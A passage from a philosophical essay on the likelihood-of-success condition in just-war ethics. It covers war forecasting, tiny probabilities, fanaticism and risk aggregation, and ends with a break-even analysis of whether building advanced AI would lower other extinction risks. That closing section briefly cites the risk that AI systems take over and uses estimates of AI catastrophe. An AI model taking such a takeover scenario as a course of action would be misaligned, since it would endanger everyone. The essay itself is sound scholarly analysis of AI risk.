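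Most of her remaining reasons also fit within the sliding scale. She points out that an invader may massacre people who surrender, that giving in may encourage other aggressors, and that foreign help may arrive after the fighting starts. Each of these increases either the harm that resistance could avert or the chance that it will succeed in doing so. A government that took them into account would be applying the condition well.

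She accepts that ordering soldiers into certain slaughter is abhorrent, as at the Battle of the Nek at Gallipoli, where Australian troops charged repeatedly into Turkish fire. She suggests moving the condition to jus in bello, so that a country could begin a war with poor odds but could not order futile attacks within it. But if a government can foresee that the whole war will consist of such attacks, it is hard to see why the objection should apply only once the fighting starts.

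### How well people predict wars

Weak countries win wars more often than one would expect from their size. In his 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft examined 200 wars fought between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger. To measure power, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and included a war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure. The weaker side won 28.5 per cent of these wars. Its share rose from 11.8 per cent in 1800–49 to 20.5 per cent in 1850–99, 34.9 per cent in 1900–49 and 51.2 per cent in 1950–99.

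Arreguín-Toft (2001) argues that the two sides' strategies predict the result better than their relative power does. A strong army tends to lose when its strategy is poorly suited to its opponent's, as can happen against guerrillas. This makes prediction possible in principle, but a government deciding whether to resist may not know what strategy the invader will use.

These percentages are not any particular country's odds. The book leaves out wars in which the balance of forces shifted dramatically towards equality, which may exclude some countries that powerful allies rescued. It also covers only wars that took place. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that uncertainty is necessary for war. If so, states tend to settle disputes when the winner would be obvious, and a country that would normally have surrendered probably has worse odds than the weak countries that fought.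 The same selection would make the outcomes of actual wars unusually hard to predict.

The starting estimate also depends on which wars are used for comparison. A Ukrainian official consulting these figures in February 2022 could have started from 28.5 per cent by using all the wars or from 51.2 per cent by using recent ones. *Revenge of the Experts*, from IGCC, a University of California institute on conflict, makes a similar point about forecasting whether war will break out. Very few pairs of countries fight in a given year, so the average rate is almost useless once troops are massing on a border.

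Statistical models can predict outcomes better than simple comparisons of strength. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, on the outcomes of militarised disputes between states and found it barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build another measure from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times as well. This shows that a bad forecast can come from misusing good data, but many of these disputes never became wars, so the result does not show how well anyone could have predicted the fighting in Ukraine.

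*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) is the largest study of how officials judge uncertainty. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were attending four institutions, including the US National War College. They gave 63,130 estimates of how likely statements about international affairs were to be true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Ninety-six per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

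The survey recorded quick intuitions, and most of its questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A government planning a war would presumably think harder. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later deliberation and that leaders often rely on them, as the Bush administration did in 2003 when it assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq. He also found similar biases when he asked about future events.

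The studies of real intelligence work that Friedman reviews are smaller and less consistent. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them too cautious. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. In the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, outcomes that forecasters thought 95 per cent likely happened about 85 per cent of the time. Forecasters can evidently learn, since two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence in Friedman's own experiment.

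Overconfidence can lead people to misapply the success condition by judging the chance of success too high or too low. A leader who is 90 per cent sure of winning should be much less sure, and so should an adviser who is 90 per cent sure that a weak country will lose. In 2022, Putin was too confident that Russia would win, and many Western observers were too confident that Ukraine would lose.

### Whether guesswork discredits the condition

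Morkevičius proposed abandoning the condition in 2024, partly because we know so little about what determines the outcomes and lengths of wars. She adds that few theorists have the military and political knowledge to estimate a particular war's chances, so a scientific-sounding term disguises a judgement that is really an art. She also thinks the condition reinforces existing inequalities of power and makes defensive wars look illegitimate.

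She is right that no one can judge a war's prospects to the nearest few per cent. This is a strong objection to a threshold such as Suárez's even chance, since a government with a chance of 0.45 could not tell that it fell short. But a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose informed people put a country's chance anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. If so much is at stake that the country needs only a 0.05 chance, it may fight, whoever is right. If the war would do so much harm that it needs a 0.8 chance, it may not fight, whoever is right. Their disagreement matters only when the required chance falls within the range of their estimates.

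Anyone judging a defensive action would still need forecasts if the condition were abandoned. Proportionality and necessity both depend on what fighting and its alternatives are likely to achieve, and so does McGraw's test of likely consequences. A decision to surrender also relies on a prediction that the invader will treat the population tolerably. Pruss, who would drop the condition, insists that proportionality must include probabilities. In one of his examples, an enemy has fired its only missile at a centuries-old cathedral, and a lone soldier has a 1 per cent chance of diverting it. If she fails, the enemy will probably capture her alive. Pruss thinks the mission is justified because she risks so little by trying. That judgement requires estimates of both her chance of success and what happens if she fails.

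Inequality of power is a better reason to improve forecasts than to stop making them. The condition favours strong states most when people estimate the odds by counting soldiers and tanks, and evidence from Carroll and Kenkel and from Arreguín-Toft suggests that this method is poor. In his doctoral thesis, McInerney also maintains that the condition is feasible to apply and does not give the United States a kind of moral immunity.

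The difficulty of forecasting how a war will go is a stronger reason not to start wars than to reject the condition. A government that starts a war of choice on a guess is gambling with other people's lives, and it can usually wait until it knows more. Syse thinks that applying the condition more rigorously could have led to very different results in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. A country under attack can't wait, and not knowing what will happen is as much a problem if it surrenders as if it resists.

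Tomasz M., a reader who commented on Pruss's essay, thinks the condition has a separate use when the consequences of failure are unknown. He changes the missile example so that nobody knows how the enemy will react if it captures the soldier. It will probably do little, but it might begin a savage persecution. The known benefits of the mission may still outweigh the known harms, but he doubts that it would be prudent to send her with only a 1 per cent chance of success. His doubt is reasonable, because a mission that will almost certainly fail is very likely to expose people to those unknown consequences.

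## Very small and unknown chances of preventing very large harms

On the sliding scale, a chance far below 1 per cent can justify killing innocent people if the harm it might avert is large enough. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a buried weapon will go off and kill all 8 billion people. Bombing the site would remove the danger, saving 8,000 people on average, but would certainly kill some bystanders. If k is 5 for a bystander, the bombing is proportionate as long as it kills fewer than 1,600 of them.

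Many people reject this verdict because the bystanders will almost certainly die for nothing. In 999,999 cases out of a million the weapon would never have gone off, and they would have lived. (If it were sure to go off, they would have died anyway, and killing them for a slim chance of saving everyone else would be much easier to justify.)

The sliding scale permits killing for even smaller chances of success. If only people now alive count, killing one bystander requires a chance better than one in 1.6 billion. If the loss of 10,000 times as many future lives also counts, a chance of about one in 16 trillion is enough. If the stakes have no upper limit, no chance is too small. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) retells Nick Bostrom's story of a stranger who offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for a little money. He is almost certainly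 lying, but he can always raise the offer until paying him has the higher expected value. A stranger could exploit the sliding scale in the same way by demanding that a soldier shoot a bystander and threatening to kill a vast number of people if she refused.

### What it costs to refuse

Refusing to act on tiny chances also has drawbacks, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with another story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting any more life is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and she dies that night.

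Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, which means that it ranks a tiny chance of a large enough gain above a sure thing, however good the sure thing is and however tiny the chance. It may be timid, which means that at some point it permits turning down a larger prize, however much larger, to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning. Or it may be intransitive, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

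They show that timidity is stranger than the ordinary caution it resembles. Suppose a timid theory ranks a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people at least as high as a 0.099 chance of saving any number. Now suppose we change the first option so that in 99 per cent of the cases where it would have worked, it saves 10,000 people, and in the other 1 per cent it saves 999. This is surely better. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes the smaller number is zero, leaving a 0.099 chance of saving a vast number. If every change was an improvement, the last option must be better than the first, which contradicts the theory's ranking.

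One timid approach caps how much value an outcome can have. But then the importance of saving people here depends on how many good lives there are in distant galaxies, because those lives may already have brought the total close to the cap.

The proof assumes that the number of people who could be saved can keep growing, so no one has to approve the bombing because of it. Moving from a defence that is sure to save 8,000 people to a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion requires swaps that cut the chance as fast as they raise the number. Someone with an ordinary aversion to risk can refuse those swaps. The dilemma becomes unavoidable once the stakes include an unlimited number of future people.

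### Accepting the verdict

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness, or something very close to it. In his main example, a donor can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson defends Fanaticism, the view that the research can be the better option however small the chance. Formally, for any probability above zero and any finite value, a gamble with that probability of some large enough finite value is better than getting the original value for certain.

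He admits that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust a vague feeling that a one in a million chance is negligible, but they are a weaker objection to someone who has done the arithmetic and still thinks it wrong to kill 1,599 people.

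Wilkinson also answers Bradley Monton's argument that maximising expected value works out well only over many repetitions, while each person has just one short life. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so the gambles average out across everyone's choices. This reply works better for donations than for the buried weapon. Even if humanity faced a million separate threats like it and bombed every time, about 1.6 billion people would be dead, and the chance that no bombing had saved anyone would be more than one in three.

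Infinite stakes are a more serious problem for recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. She already prefers the same chance of some huge finite good to that finite good, and the infinite one is better still. By similar reasoning, an inquisitor who thought there was any chance that burning a heretic would save one soul from eternal torment would have to think the burning worthwhile. Wilkinson's view is about which option is better, so one can accept it and still hold that rights forbid the burning. But the sliding scale cannot supply that restriction if k is finite, because large enough stakes would outweigh it.

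### Ignoring tiny chances

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The stranger could then no longer sway his victim, but the view needs a threshold for "very small". Kosonen reports several proposals. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, proposed one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which sensible people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion and thinks that the threshold may reasonably vary from person to person. Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds would therefore rule out the bombing, while Monton's is far too low to do so.

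A worse difficulty is that one can divide a large chance into many negligible ones. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some enormous number and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, yet every possible result has a tiny probability, so a player who ignored tiny probabilities would have nothing to consider. Similarly, a rescue with a 50% chance of success might succeed in a trillion slightly different ways, each with a negligible probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, concludes that people who ignore improbable possibilities will choose differently depending on how the world is described.

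A risk of harm can also be divided among many people. If a bomb will land at random in a country of 50 million people and kill one of them, each resident's risk is one in 50 million. An army that ignored chances that small could drop the bomb without counting anyone's death. The same problem arises when many people each contribute a little to preventing a harm. If 10,000 soldiers each add one in a million to the chance of stopping a massacre, together they add one in 100, but under the same rule each soldier could ignore his own contribution.

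Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids the first of these problems. It ranks the possible results from worst to best and disregards only the extremes, except to break ties. The rescue then keeps its even chance, because most of the ways it could succeed are not extreme. But the rule has absurd effects for chances close to the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a slightly smaller chance of saving 8 billion people is worth less than a slightly larger chance of saving one person. Kosonen adds that someone who follows this rule can end up paying for something she could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues more generally that any precise procedure for ignoring small chances leads either to similarly fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences.

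According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks people who doubt fanaticism should accept that some options have no ranking, so a person need be neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. This suits a donor, who may then give to either charity. It is less helpful to someone considering the bombing, because a lesser-evil justification requires the good to be much larger than the harm, and it is hard to see how she could claim that if the two have no ranking.

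### Small risks to many against certain death for a few

Rights may explain why the bombing is wrong without any general rule about small chances. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that killing an innocent person is a more serious wrong the more likely the killer thought she was to kill one. In his example, Allie demolishes a building for profit and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version she thought there was a 0.01 chance that someone was there. In the other she had heard a voice and thought the chance was 0.8. Lazar thinks she wrongs Bruce more in the second version.

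Lazar gives two reasons. First, by going ahead at a probability of 0.8, Allie shows that she values sparing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times her profits, whereas at 0.01 she could value it at up to 100 times. Second, she makes Bruce's survival depend more on luck, which undermines his security. Lazar extends this to lesser-evil cases, where a riskier killing needs a weightier good to justify it. On the sliding scale, the chance of killing a bystander would then count twice, once in the expected harm and again by raising k.

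The bombing is certain to kill, so it would have the highest k. But doubling k to 10 only lowers the limit from 1,600 deaths to 800. Lazar's first reason does not count against a low chance of success either. A commander who kills 1,599 people for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion gives each life she takes about five times the weight of a life she might save. She would show the same attitude if she killed them to save 8,000 people for certain.

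A more direct objection is that many weak claims may not add up to outweigh a strong one. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar starts from the common view that one should save a person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache, though saving enough people's legs might outweigh saving one life. He counts a smaller claim against a life only if the person who holds it would have no duty to bear the loss herself so that the other person could live. She would have a duty to bear a headache, but not to lose her legs. A one-in-a-million risk of death looks more like the headache, since people run small risks of killing someone when they drive to buy popcorn. If so, each of the 8 billion people has a claim too weak to count against a bystander's certain death, and the bombing is wrong even if it kills only one person.

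*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) tests this reasoning with a choice between eliminating a one in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die and saving 100 Texans from certain death. Protecting New York saves 800 people on average, but the two most popular ways of limiting aggregation favour saving the Texans.

The first, the ex ante view, discounts each person's claim by her own risk. Francis thinks a second case refutes it. A lottery will select 800 of the 8 million New Yorkers to die, and one can save either them or a Californian called Ted. Each New Yorker again has a one in 10,000 chance of dying, so the view favours Ted, although 800 people will certainly die if one saves him. Similarly, if a poison were sure to kill 8,000 unknown people out of 8 billion, the ex ante view would forbid killing one bystander to stop it.

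The second, the ex post view, gives full weight to a death whenever someone is sure to die, even if nobody knows who. But the usual versions give little weight to a small chance that anyone will die. They would therefore allow the killing that stops the poison and forbid the bombing, which is probably what most people want. The difficulty is that each of the 8 billion people faces the same one-in-a-million risk in both cases, so the strength of each person's claim must depend on what would happen to everybody else. Francis objects that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons. The view also seems to forbid vaccinating 100 million children against a serious disease if the vaccine carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, because some child will almost certainly die.

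Francis concludes that the New Yorkers' claims count and that one should save them. His cases concern whom to rescue, and killing the Texans would need a stronger justification than not rescuing them. But someone who agrees with him can no longer dismiss the 8 billion people's claims merely because each person faces a small risk, and can only dispute the size of k.

Small risks are even harder to dismiss when they are repeated. Lazar points out that if enough people run small risks for trivial benefits, someone will eventually die for something as minor as popcorn. Dougherty argues that it is inconsistent to permit such risks but deny that many small benefits can outweigh a life. *Permissibility and the aggregation of risks* replies that his argument relies on an ambiguity about permissibility. Even if that reply succeeds, a government that often takes small risks with people's lives cannot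 judge each decision in isolation.

### Low chances and speculative chances

So far the one-in-a-million chance has been known, but chances this small are often guesses. Suppose surgeons have performed a desperate operation 20,000 times and saved 20 patients, a success rate of one in 1,000. An inventor with an untested device, who hasn't worked out how it would help, also puts his chance of saving a patient at one in 1,000. The formula gives both chances the same weight. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world is, and notes that one might treat only one of these as zero.

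There are good reasons to treat the surgeons' case differently from the inventor's. The surgeons' figure might really be one in 800 or one in 1,300, but not one in a million, while the inventor's evidence doesn't rule out a chance that low. When the stakes are high, such differences greatly affect how many deaths are permissible. The bombing may permissibly kill up to 1,599 people if its chance of success is one in a million, but only one if it is one in a billion. No one can reliably tell those chances apart without a track record or a tested mechanism.

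The chance that an act will backfire can also be unknown. The surgeons' records show how many patients the operation killed, but someone who can't rule out that bombing the site will save humanity may also be unable to rule out that it will set off the weapon. If both chances are one in a million, the bombing saves nobody on average and still kills the bystanders. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, make a similar reply to the stranger who promises happy days. They keep standard decision theory by appealing to the "many muggers" who might reward the opposite choice.

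None of this justifies ignoring a small chance that rests on good evidence. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that a risk of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is nothing like Pascal's wager on God. People sensibly wear seatbelts on short journeys, for example. But wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* denies that this example shows that large sacrifices are justified at one-in-a-million odds.

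### When the chance is a range

If the evidence does not support any single number, one can state the chance as an imprecise probability, which is a range of numbers that are each compatible with the evidence. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson list imprecise probabilities and extremely low probabilities as separate complications for Pascal's wager. Lazar sets aside cases without defined probabilities in his work on aggregation.

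Suppose a strike on a depot will certainly kill 10 bystanders and may prevent an attack that would kill 1,000 people. With k at 5, the weighted harm is 50, so the strike needs more than a 0.05 chance of success to be proportionate. The evidence is consistent with any chance from 0.001 to 0.3. At 0.3, the strike saves 300 people on average and is easily proportionate. At 0.001, it saves one on average, and the weighted harm is 50 times the good. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

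| Rule | Verdict on the strike |
|---|---|
| Use the midpoint of the range, about 0.15 | Permissible |
| Weight the two ends according to one's optimism | Permissible if the upper end gets more than about 16 per cent of the weight |
| Minimise the largest possible regret | Strike, since the most one could regret is 49 units if one strikes and 250 if one does not |
| Permit an act if any number in the range supports it | Permissible |
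| Permit an act only if every number in the range supports it | Wrong |

Using the arithmetic midpoint of the range isn't neutral, because the geometric mean of 0.001 and 0.3 is about 0.017, and at that chance the strike is wrong. Weighting the ends makes the choice explicit but gives no reason for any particular weight. Minimising regret brings back the problem of the stranger, who can make refusal look as regrettable as he likes by naming a larger number of victims.

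The last two rules differ over who gets the benefit of the doubt. If one supporting number is enough, a government can kill bystanders on its most optimistic adviser's estimate. That seems wrong, because anyone who justifies killing as the lesser evil owes the people she kills some assurance that the good is much larger than the harm. The most cautious rule meets this demand, but the 1,000 people under threat could reasonably complain that they were dying because of someone else's ignorance. It would also forbid most defences that endanger bystanders, since a pessimist can nearly always extend the range of estimates down towards zero. A workable version would exclude numbers with little evidence behind them. If there is time to send a scout to the depot, the necessity condition requires it, because finding out more is a less harmful alternative.

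The case for caution is weaker when the defence endangers only a guilty attacker. Suppose k is 0.05 and a victim can save herself only by killing her attacker. She also needs more than a 0.05 chance of success, and her evidence may give the same range, from 0.001 to 0.3. It seems fair to let her rely on the upper end, since he is the one forcing her to guess.

In the buried weapon case, the cautious rule forbids the bombing if one in a million is only the top of a range that reaches down almost to zero. It does so without treating small chances as zero. If engineers examined the weapon and established that the chance was one in a million, the rule would no longer settle the case, and the decision would again depend on whether 8 billion very small claims can outweigh the lives of the people near the site.

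## The claim that advanced AI would lower other extinction risks

Some supporters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make an argument that resembles the case for bombing the buried weapon. They accept that building such AI could kill everyone, but argue that humanity also faces continuing risks of extinction from causes such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Advanced AI, they say, could remove much of this danger, for example by countering new pathogens or helping governments to avoid war. If so, taking the one-off risk of building it may make humanity more likely to survive.

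In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble anyway. Once built, it could help reduce or eliminate other risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. He concluded that people should build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

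In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that sufficiently advanced AI "could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival". He suggests that it could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help countries coordinate, and counter new bioweapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of technological development into years or months. This could bring much better tools for cooperation and government, but also the risk that AI systems take over.

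Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued for pressing on despite the risks. The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses two of his essays in *Full speed ahead!*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) looks forward to a century's worth of scientific progress in a decade. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes many ways in which AI could go terribly wrong, but in Häggström's account Amodei still insists that developing more capable AI is the only way to go. The essay ends, "We have no time to lose." Amodei's argument is related to the claim that advanced AI would lower other extinction risks, but it is not the same, because faster science would lower the risk of extinction only if it did more for vaccines and other defences than for new weapons.

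### Bostrom's argument from ageing and disease

Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions other extinction risks, but its calculations hardly depend on them. The calculations concern how long people now alive can expect to live, which Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective. Without advanced AI, ageing and disease will kill most of these people. About 170,000 people die every day from these and other causes. Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective for later work. That perspective also counts possible future generations and makes extinction a central concern.

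Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live several more months, and her small daily risk of death adds up. The operation might kill her at once, but if it works, she gains many years of better health. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas the patient is in danger whatever she does.

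His simplest model, which he calls go/no-go, compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

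**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumption about medicine. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, and life were no better in other ways, the limit would be 33 per cent.

His other models allow people to wait while research makes AI safer. In the simplest, one person in 40 dies each year until the launch, and the AI risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, his formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 19 per cent. It is therefore best to launch at once if the risk starts at 10 per cent, and to wait about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

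More elaborate versions allow for people who care less about distant years or who dislike risking their lives. They also assume that researchers will probably make the fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to study. In these versions, the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom writes that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", but he says that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. One reason is that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military programmes.

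None of these models includes the loss of humanity's future. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies reduces average life expectancy exactly as much as the certain death of a randomly chosen 97 per cent of people, and Bostrom allows in a footnote that x can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. But in the second case, the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants and rebuild. Anyone who cares about humanity's survival, apart from the interests of people now alive, will think the 97 per cent chance of extinction is much worse.

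Häggström finds the restriction to existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. Bostrom cites one of his own papers, from 2003, which shows that even very long delays can in theory be best from the impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk. Häggström accuses him of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If critics called the conclusions reckless, Bostrom could then answer that he was only working out what one perspective implies. This charge is harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and abstract. A stronger objection is that a policy affecting humanity's whole future needs the analysis he postponed.

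Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. The heart patient decides whether to risk her own life, but whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He doubts they would, because he thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, which Bostrom's models do not measure either. They calculate what would serve people's interests, on various assumptions about how much people value longer and better lives.

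### State risks and step risks

The argument about extinction therefore needs a separate calculation. It draws on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which Bostrom appears to have introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. For instance, if nobody can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Building superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

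State risks give people a reason to leave the vulnerable condition as soon as possible. Step risks give no general reason to hurry or to wait, because waiting may or may not make the transition safer. In these terms, the claim about AI is that humanity should accept a step risk to end its state risks.

AI might turn out to be a state risk as well. The danger from building it ends with the transition only if the AI and every later system that people or AI build stay safe. A 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, instead assumes that AI carries a constant annual risk of causing extinction for as long as society keeps running it. An annual risk of 0.1 per cent would add up to about 9.5 per cent over a century.

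Some of the other dangers may also be step risks, and then the order of the steps matters. Bostrom gave an example of this in 2003. Suppose that developing nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and makes nanotechnology safe, the total risk is 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 14.5 per cent. But if the extra time let researchers halve the risk from superintelligence, the total would fall to 9.75 per cent, and developing nanotechnology first would be slightly safer.

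In 2021 Binder published a simple model of when to deploy advanced AI, which Bostrom describes as a trade-off between an accumulating background risk and the one-off risk from superintelligence. Suppose that other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, that successful AI would end this danger for good, and that research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. Starting from an AI risk of 10 per cent, waiting a year lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds only 0.1 per cent of background risk, so waiting is clearly better. The two effects balance when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, which would take about 22 years.

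With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula permits a launch at 19 per cent. The two models differ so much because Bostrom's includes ordinary deaths, at a rate of one person in 40 each year, while Binder's includes only human extinction.

### How large the other risks are

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that this includes an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction, so his estimates for extinction alone can be no higher than these figures. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) report his figures of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in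 6 for all causes together in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated long-term risks. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with records of accurate forecasting. The table compares Ord's figures with the superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

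| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: over a tenth of humanity killed, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 17% | 9% |

Nuclear war probably looks so much worse in the second column because the columns measure different outcomes. A nuclear war could kill a billion people and still leave billions alive. The superforecasters gave far lower estimates for extinction, putting the chance that disease would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at only about 0.01 per cent.

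The tournament's AI experts gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records do not show which group to believe. Accuracy on those questions is also weak evidence of anyone's ability to forecast extinction, because the questions covered only a few years.

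In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if AI capabilities advanced rapidly by 2030. Catastrophe was again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The median estimates were 10 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15 per cent for one from any cause. If these experts are right, AI would create about two-thirds of the total risk, which is more than it could remove by reducing other dangers.

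All these numbers are judgements rather than measurements. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* regards even this margin of error as surprisingly narrow, and suggests that people may not know the right order of magnitude.

### A break-even calculation

A small model shows how these figures bear on the claim. Let r be the chance that other causes will end humanity this century if nobody builds advanced AI, and let a be the chance that building it ends humanity. If humanity survives that step, let p be the chance that the AI protects humanity by removing a share f of the other risks. If the AI doesn't protect humanity, those risks don't change.

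Without AI, the chance of surviving the century is 1 − r. With AI, humanity has to survive both the AI and whatever is left of the other risks, and the chance of this is (1 − a) × (1 − r(1 − pf)). Building AI leaves the chance of survival unchanged when the two are equal, which gives the break-even AI risk:

**a = rpf ÷ (1 − r(1 − pf))**

Building AI raises humanity's chance of surviving the century if the AI risk is below this level, and lowers that chance if the risk is above it.

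Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war give an r of about 0.034. If AI were certain to protect humanity and removed both risks completely, p and f would both be 1 and the break-even AI risk would be 3.4 per cent. If AI had only a 50 per cent chance of protecting humanity, and removed half the risk if it did, pf would be 0.25 and the break-even AI risk would be about 0.9 per cent. Both results are well below Ord's 10 per cent estimate of the risk from AI.

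AI might also remove other dangers. Ord gave 1 in 30 to unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 to a group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios. He put the total risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, so all the other causes together come to about 7.4 per cent, assuming that the risks are independent. Even if AI were certain to remove them all, building it would reduce the total risk only if its own risk were below 7.4 per cent. Ord's 10 per cent also allows for the possibility that nobody builds dangerous AI this century, so his estimate of the risk from actually building it should be at least as high. On his figures, building AI lowers humanity's chance of surviving the century with its potential intact.

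The table gives the break-even AI risk for these values of r and for a much lower one, closer to the superforecasters' estimate for disease. The last column compares building AI now with building it ten years later.

| Other risks this century | AI certainly removes them all, compared with never building it | pf = 0.25, compared with never building it | AI certainly removes them all, compared with building it in ten years |
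|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 3.4% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.35% |
| 7.4% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% |

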